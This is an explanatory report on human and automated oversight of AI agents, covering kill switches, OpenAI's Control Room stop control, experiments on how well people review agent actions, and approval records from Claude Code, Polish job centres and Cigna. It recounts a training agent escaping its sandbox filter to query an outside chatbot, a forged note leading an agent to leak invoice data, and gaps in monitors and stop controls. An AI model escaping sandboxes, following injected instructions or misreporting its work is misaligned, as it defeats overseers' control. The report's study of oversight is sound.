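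Nvidia opposes mandatory controls in its hardware, and argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. This is a serious objection because one stolen signing key could let an attacker license forbidden chips or shut down lawful ones in many countries. Spreading the key among several authorities through m-of-n approval would reduce the danger, but an attacker might exploit a flaw in the firmware instead. Customers abroad may also refuse chips that a foreign government can disable. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door.

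Owners of the chips would also have unlimited time to attack them. Petrie acknowledged that a firmware-based system would be vulnerable to physical tampering, but thought the tampering might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Manufacturers can undo a restriction by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it mistakenly released software that removed the limit.

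If the security held, a chip licence would limit how much computing a chip could do without new permission. This requires that owners cannot bypass the chip's restrictions, that the regulator can protect its key, and that developers cannot switch to unlicensed chips. The last condition is hard to meet because millions of chips already in use would remain unlicensed unless their owners installed the update.

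### Stop controls

A stop control halts a system that is already running, but it doesn't require a human to authorize actions beforehand. Bengio and colleagues also treat interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for AI agents, and a company may need both.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in each job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, these monitors respond to a possible problem by alerting staff or pausing the job directly, depending on the risk. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses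 if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores, or caches, earlier permissions instead of checking with Control Room each time. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. Until then, an agent that issues one command a second could issue another 35 before it stops. Refusing further output also does not reverse a payment the agent has already sent, and it may not end a program the agent has started on another computer.

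If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. Without this rule, an attacker could begin by disabling the stop control. The rule also means that a technical fault can halt OpenAI's research on all its frontier models. The company can accept that for research, but a hospital that depends on a model might not. OpenAI's public services use a different, more centralized setup, which according to 凤凰网 has its own means of withdrawing a model.

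Control Room's 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop. The delay before that can be much longer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection took about 12 of the roughly 160 minutes between the first successful question and the end of the run. A faster halt would have helped only if it had worked automatically or if someone had decided to use it.

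American politicians disagree about who should have the power to stop an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A proposal by Senator John Kennedy would leave that power with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. A company can act faster than the government and knows its own system better, but it loses money when it stops a product, so the government may be more willing to intervene.

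Either bill would face a practical problem that Stan takes from a Bloomberg report. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. A stop control guarantees a halt only on the machines connected to it. It also works only if someone notices the danger in time, has the authority to act and is willing to use it.

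California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials on 18 September to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Such a check should measure the time from the first alert and include the staff on duty. If it measured only from when someone pressed the button, a company could pass and still take two and a half hours after the first alert to stop an agent.

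## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

Approval gates, split keys and stop controls all leave the decision to a person, who may approve the wrong thing. In an experiment, researchers plant harmful requests so they can count how many the reviewer refuses.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

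The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points in either direction.

The human catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not state how the vendor chose when to substitute that command. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline reflects which testers remained rather than fatigue.

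The setting may have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own code, and they would not have lost a database or a job by making a mistake. Some may have reasoned that approving the command was harmless because a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. On the other hand, they should have been more careful than usual, since they knew they were being evaluated and the command was meant to be obvious.

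Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also gives no false refusal rate for either side in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The real classifier was more selective, according to earlier Anthropic figures from real use quoted in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which show that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The paper also reports a harder test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope is not. Automated review missed some of the actions that exceeded that scope. The programmer Simon Willison points out that even with clearly dangerous commands, 11% would have got through.

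None of these doubts could account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The 13.6% figure is less certain to apply to developers protecting their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although its experiment offers no evidence that they would do it well.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Lay users did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of travel preparations. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's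 bank transactions.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance and either let each one proceed or escalated it to the participant. The third group began by setting standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act.

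| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions outside the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when prompted about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The automated reviewer escalated all seven actions that went beyond the task, along with three that the task required. Participants then approved almost half of the seven. The 53.9% catch rate therefore also reflects human decisions, and it is close to the rate for people who reviewed every action. If the software had blocked everything it escalated, it would have stopped all seven actions, but it would also have blocked the three required ones and left the user without a ride to the airport.

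Participants with standing rules blocked the least, chiefly because most of their rules only required the assistant to ask. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten allowed the action. The seven unrequested actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules permitted 15. Participants decided the other 199 themselves and approved 133. They had therefore approved, when asked, about nine out of ten of the unrequested actions that the assistant carried out.

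These participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, while people without rules approved 40%. This difference is harder to explain. Part of it is due to selection, because people who had chosen "never" for private information received no prompts about it, which left more permissive people answering. But even if every automatic outcome counts as the decision of the person who set the rule, this group allowed 60% of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made people feel that the dangerous cases were already taken care of, but this is a guess, since Yan did not ask for reasons.

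Before the task, participants answered questions about what an assistant should be free to do. "Ask" rules later referred 56 actions to participants who had said the assistant should never take actions of that kind, and the participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so participants' sense of control did not indicate where protection was weaker.

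Yan assigned some late participants only to the standing rules group, which weakens the random comparison, but the result was similar among the 94 people assigned earlier. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review did not. The four categories were also broad. A user who wants the assistant to buy a train ticket but not a lounge pass can hardly choose "allow" or "never" for all spending. Narrower rules, such as rules by recipient or amount, might have led to more firm decisions.

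### 60% and 14%

Lay users caught about 60% of bad requests and professional testers about 14%. This is surprising because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while one of the lay users' unrequested actions was adding $12 of travel insurance.

Bad requests were far more common in Yan's study, at seven out of 18, than in Anthropic's test, where each session had one bad command and could run to more than 50 prompts. A participant in Yan's study who had just refused a lounge pass had reason to look closely at the next request, while everything Anthropic's testers saw before the bad command gave them reason to relax. Checking less when errors are rare can be a sensible way to save effort. In *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 experiment on AI reviewers, a model with information about the error rate checked almost nothing when errors were rare and almost everything when they were common.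 But a rare bad request could still be one that deletes the company's data.

The wording differed too. Yan's participants read plain sentences such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while prompts from coding agents usually show a command whose effect the reader has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 user reports it examined to uninformative prompts of this kind. For instance, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

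Finally, Yan's participants only had to supervise. Their instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant, and the questions beforehand mentioned unrequested purchases and public posts. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done, and each prompt interrupted it.

The researchers' definition of a bad action may explain part of the difference. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. The task did not include this call, but many travellers might welcome it. Excluding it raises the group's catch rate to 68%. A clearly dangerous command would be hard to defend on similar grounds.

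In a third experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were harmful, and people who saw only a short description refused 45% of the harmful ones. This fits the idea that reviewers catch more when bad requests are common. However, none of the three experiments varied the share of bad requests while keeping the wording and the task the same, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the gap.

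Neither group's catch rate can simply be applied to the payments officer from the earlier example, because she resembles both groups. Reviewing is her job and she reads amounts and names instead of code, as Yan's participants did, but fraudulent invoices may reach her as rarely as dangerous commands reached Anthropic's testers.

### Code that looked right

Some reviewers have to judge finished work whose faults are much harder to see than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite containing a fault in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

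Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the compulsory check, but they often chose extra steps that could not have exposed the fault, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the program would show the full amount instead of a zero balance. Participants produced revealing evidence of this kind in 35 cases. In five of them, they did not recognize what the evidence on the screen meant.

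People who missed a fault were usually confident that there was none, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. An employer therefore cannot find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better indicator, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the fault and 5.8 when they missed it. This supports using time stamps as evidence of hasty approval, with the caveat that repairing a fault itself takes time.

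Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating work to an agent apparently does not teach people to check that work, which fits Bainbridge's concern about reviewers who have never done the job by hand.

Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants resolved hidden faults after the agent had visibly failed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 when the fault came in the next task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is unreliable. If the effect is real, reviewers' extra care after a failure wears off after about one correct task.

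### Traces of an agent's work

A natural response is to show reviewers more of what the agent did. Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

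In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, although the information was in the trace among a great deal of other material.

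The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summary types. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

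In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one. They were also faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271 when they identified a wrong answer. They felt more certain too, and their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was 4.8 out of seven, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

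With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The added confidence still deserves attention, because a confident reviewer has little reason to ask a colleague. The display's green check marks may have encouraged that confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a check mark next to that requirement. The display only reorganized the agent's account, so it fails the condition that a reviewer needs independent information.

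In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Agents that a person supervised live avoided more of these manipulations than agents working alone, but some still worked, and the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load increased.

### Second reviewers

A two-person rule relies on one reviewer catching what the other misses. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether this happens by comparing two-person crews with individuals, all using automated aids. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to make errors of omission and commission.

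Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, a partial exception to the conclusion reported earlier that training does not help. The difference makes sense, since a warning can prompt people to question a recommendation on the screen but doesn't tell them where to look when no recommendation appears.

Hospitals have used two-person rules for decades, and many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. At those rates, it takes about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error, and the study's researchers doubted that the effect was clinically important. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes an Australian hospital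 that switched from two nurses to one and recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These counts are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction, and incident reports omit errors that nobody noticed.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies had not defined or measured whether the second nurse checked independently, which may explain the weak results. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In countersigning, which hospital researchers call a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows that answer and confirms it.

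Countersigning seems to be the normal practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks. Only about 1% of the checks were independent, and the primed ones brought no significant benefit. Because hardly any of the nurses gave an independent second opinion, research of this kind provides very little evidence about the value of one, though it provides a lot about countersigning.

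In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, a rule required two nurses to sign for medication. Staff were short of time and colleagues, so they countersigned in a process that the researchers considered "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole procedure for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Even in a simulation designed to test them, reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one out of seven items in the double check, and fewer than half checked the dosage.

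When two officers review an AI agent's payment, the second could be primed by both the agent's recommendation and her colleague's approval. The company can avoid the colleague's influence by hiding each officer's decision until both have answered, and reduce the agent's by showing both officers the original invoice before the agent's summary. Software can enforce these steps more easily than a busy ward can, because it controls what each person sees. But software cannot make either officer read what it shows, and the company has to pay for two full reviews.

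Anthropic's experiment gives some indication of how a different pair, a person and a program, would perform. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, barely more than the 937 that the classifier stopped alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at their overall rate, they would have refused about 16 of them, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

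### Remedies and their costs

The clearest improvement in these experiments came from giving reviewers the facts they needed. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A forged note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can tell only from the history that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

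They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, and each person decided on six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instruction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
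| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction, stated what the action would do given the earlier steps, and linked that statement to the evidence. Separate software recorded the steps, so the screen did not depend on the agent's account. Most of the gain came from adding information. The rearrangement saved time, but its effect on harmful approvals was uncertain, plausibly anywhere from a 20-percentage-point decrease to a four-point increase. It made no difference when the harm depended on several steps, as participants approved seven of 30 such requests with either layout.

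In the earlier example of 1,000 payment orders with 20 harmful ones, replacing the short description with the fullest screen would catch about six more harmful orders. It would also cause about 57 more refusals of harmless ones and, going by the median times, take almost five more hours. This tradeoff is well worth it for large payments but may not be for small ones. The estimate is too optimistic if people read less carefully when 2% of requests are harmful instead of half.

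Another remedy is to make people form a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants, along with two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped the most, so a company that adopts such a design should expect complaints from its reviewers and pressure to remove it.

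The method needs some adaptation for approving an agent's actions, because the request already contains the agent's answer. The payments officer could type in the amount and account number from the original invoice before seeing the agent's order, and the software would then compare these entries with the order. This would expose a changed amount but not a forged invoice, and it would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

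Feedback may also help. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned after three tasks which of their solutions had actually worked. They resolved 28% of the hidden faults before the feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Since everyone received the feedback, practice may account for some of the improvement. Feedback is easy to give where someone can establish the right answer, so this is one of the more promising ideas for an employer to try.

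Telling people they are accountable helps less than one might hope. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on some pilots in flight scenarios and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may reflect differences between pilots more than the effect of accountability. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere statement that she checked an invoice is weak evidence that she did.

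*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found, in an experiment with 48 people, that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. Earlier checks can save time by stopping an agent from building on a mistake, but they mean more prompts. Neither the faster completion nor the preference shows that people caught more mistakes.

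### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory studies are most useful for comparing designs. If researchers randomly assign people to one of two screens and give everyone the same requests, a reliable difference in catch rate is due to the screens. The better screen will probably also be better in the workplace, even if both catch rates are lower there. The catch rates themselves are much less likely to carry over to other settings, as the gap between 14% and 60% shows.

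Rare harm is especially hard to reproduce in an experiment. If one payment order in 1,000 is fraudulent, a participant would have to review 20,000 orders to see 20 frauds. Researchers avoid this by planting many bad requests, which keeps people alert, or by planting one per person, as Anthropic did, which requires a thousand people. Neither method shows how a reviewer performs after six months in the same job. She may have stopped reading the orders, or may know the suppliers so well that she immediately notices a changed account number.

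Participants also face no consequences for refusing, such as a manager asking them to justify it or a supplier calling about a late payment. Without the pressure that discouraged Poland's employment advisers from overriding the algorithm, an experiment could overestimate how freely people refuse at work. It could also underestimate this, because participants have no money or data of their own to protect, and the two errors may not cancel out.

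A company can better estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting harmless test requests among real ones, as the EDPS suggests. If one order in 500 were a test, a team that reviewed 1,000 orders a day would see about 40 tests in 20 working days. If the team caught 20, the true rate would be between roughly 35% and 65%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would describe the company's own reviewers with their usual screens and workload. The tests would have to resemble real fraud closely, since reviewers who learned to recognize them would score well and still approve forged invoices.

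## Approval records from working systems

An organisation that has never planted a test request still has a log of who approved what, and often how quickly. The approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers let through, is the easiest figure to calculate from the log, but it is also easy to misread. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

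### What an approval rate can show

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can have very different catch rates, like the careful officer and the one who refused at random in the earlier example. The approval rate is more useful with an estimate of how common bad requests are. Even if every refusal is correct, the catch rate cannot be higher than the share of requests refused divided by the share that are bad. If 10% of requests are bad and a reviewer refuses 3%, she has caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 0.1% are bad, the same 3% refusal rate is consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 100%.

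Review times are better evidence of rubber-stamping. If a file takes several minutes to read and the approvals are two seconds apart, nobody read the files. Long review times prove less, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was away. Known errors are better evidence still. When a fault in the software comes to light, the organisation can count how many of the affected cases its reviewers approved. It can also compare easy cases with hard ones. A payments officer who spends four seconds each on a €50 reorder and a first payment of €50,000 to a new supplier, and refuses both kinds at the same low rate, is probably not reading either.

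### Users who remove the gate

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are evidently willing to object to some of what the agent proposes. But a plan describes the work in ordinary language, and a user may reject it because she prefers a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. Neither the 39% nor the 3% measures how often users catch dangerous actions. The experiment with 1,053 testers remains the better evidence that people overlook dangerous commands.

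The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic reported growth of about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

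These users chose to turn off approval prompts in the product's settings. Some had good reason to, since Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments, but its figures do not separate those sessions from the rest. A company that looked only at answered prompts would still miss a quarter of its sessions. To judge whether approval is mandatory in practice, it would have to count the actions that ran without a prompt.

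Anthropic responded by making a classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this auto mode, the program ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried actions classified as unsafe, so a 97% approval rate for the prompts that follow would be much more worrying than the same rate for routine ones.

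### Harm in manual and automated sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under each arrangement. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

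Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could distort the comparison. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 24 in each ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 automated sessions but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, an otherwise harmless session was flagged because the classifier blocked an attempt. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions it examined.

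Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and users who follow this advice will use manual mode for more of their riskiest work, such as tasks where the agent has access to a live database and could delete rows from it. Some manual sessions may also have contained commands that no one saw because a broad allow rule approved them automatically.

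The result agrees with the tester experiment, which did not have these selection problems, and makes it harder to argue that manual approval protects people much better in real use than in a test. But it is only weak evidence that auto mode is more than twice as safe. To test that claim, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to a mode and count harm in all their sessions.

### Overrides at Polish job centres

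The Polish job centres described earlier recorded even fewer objections. Counsellors could change the category that the profiling software assigned to an unemployed person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that 49.3% of counsellors had done this at least once, but that they did it in only 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the end of the system, puts that share at just under one in 100, and another count was higher but still below 4%.

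If only 5% of the categories were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58% could have corrected at most about 12% of the errors. The true error rate is unknown, partly because the ministry had adjusted the scoring to put set proportions of people in each category. But an error could have serious consequences. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third category, which in practice offered most of them no help, and they could not appeal.

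Lack of time was one reason for the low figure. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor had to enter the other 16 during an interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per answer. A year later most interviews took four minutes or less.

Disagreeing also took more effort than agreeing. A counsellor who changed a category had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could check them. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. In many offices the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

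*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on this kind of oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Automation bias would be at most part of the explanation, because a counsellor can see that a category is wrong and still decide changing it is not worth the trouble.

The official figure also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said that for homeless people she sometimes ticked "too much competition" and sometimes a lack of job-search skills. Because the software calculated the category from such answers, a counsellor could influence the result before it appeared. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff worked around the system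 without openly correcting it.

An override rate can therefore be low whether or not staff are using their own judgment. The workarounds may have helped some people, but they left no reason on file, so nobody could check whether two homeless applicants had received the same treatment. If the job centres had made open corrections easier, they would have learned more about where the software failed.

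Staff accepted more than 99% of the profiling system's results, but they did not all trust it. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the rules on what personal data it used were not in an act of parliament, and the government abolished it in 2019.

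### 1.2 seconds per claim

The review times at the American health insurer Cigna are harder to explain innocently. Citing internal company records, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

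Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the treatment on a claim is on a list accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and automatically pays the claims that match. According to ProPublica, a doctor could sign denials for the others in batches without opening the patients' files. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor from the same investigation: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

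The average of 1.2 seconds per denial could include some careful reviews, but only a few. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. Unlike an approval rate, this calculation does not depend on how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna replied that the process lets it pay providers quickly and gives medical directors more time for complex cases. It also said, according to a reporter interviewed on PBS, that a denial should not lead to extra costs for patients who use in-network providers. The first argument is reasonable as a defence of automation. If a claim fails a simple check of codes, a doctor may have little to add, and her time may be better spent elsewhere. But then the company should describe the denial as automatic, because a patient who sees a doctor's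 signature will assume that a doctor considered the case.

Former medical directors described pressure to work fast. In a later investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum (republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance), three of them discussed a spreadsheet that Cigna had shared with more than 70 doctors, which let them compare how many cases each had handled. One manager called it the "productivity dashboard". A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow on it, but it tracked doctors' work in general and is not evidence about PxDx in particular.

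Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's wording requires more than a doctor who "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision. Like the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, the court did not accept that a person's formal role at the end of the process was enough.

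At this stage the court had to accept most of the patients' allegations as true, so its ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved as alleged. The court ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the complaint about the algorithm, because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims. It also found that none of the six had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the benefits they sought.

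By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, and another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet tested the 1.2-second figure, which journalists drew from company records.

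### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault revealed how reviewers handled wrong information. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, or send it for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. The tool calculates the score from administrative records and does not use what the caller says. If any child scores at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

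After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, causing the tool to display incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 10,946 calls up to the end of 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of cases and too high in 24%, although usually not by much. Of the 2,849 calls that should have triggered the supervisor requirement, 1,958 did not.

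Workers screened in about the same share of calls, roughly 77%, whether or not the tool displayed the requirement. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated fewer of those 1,958 calls, so they did not depend on the displayed score alone. Their decisions did change after the tool arrived, since they had screened in 65% of comparable calls before it existed.

The fault did not affect calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low may have involved more obvious danger, which would have led workers to screen them in more often. Fogliato and colleagues therefore checked the outcomes of the screened-in calls. When workers screened in a call with too low a score, the county was more likely to offer the family services or reopen an earlier case than it was for calls with a similar but correctly displayed score. The workers seem to have recognised a real risk that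 the tool had understated. This is good evidence that they were using other information, but it cannot show how many dangerous calls they missed, because the county did not investigate the calls they screened out.

The results were less favourable when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers appeared more likely to screen in these calls, which appeared less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such calls, too few for a firm conclusion. But the pattern fits the Polish experience, since this was the only situation in which workers had to ask someone else before overriding the software.

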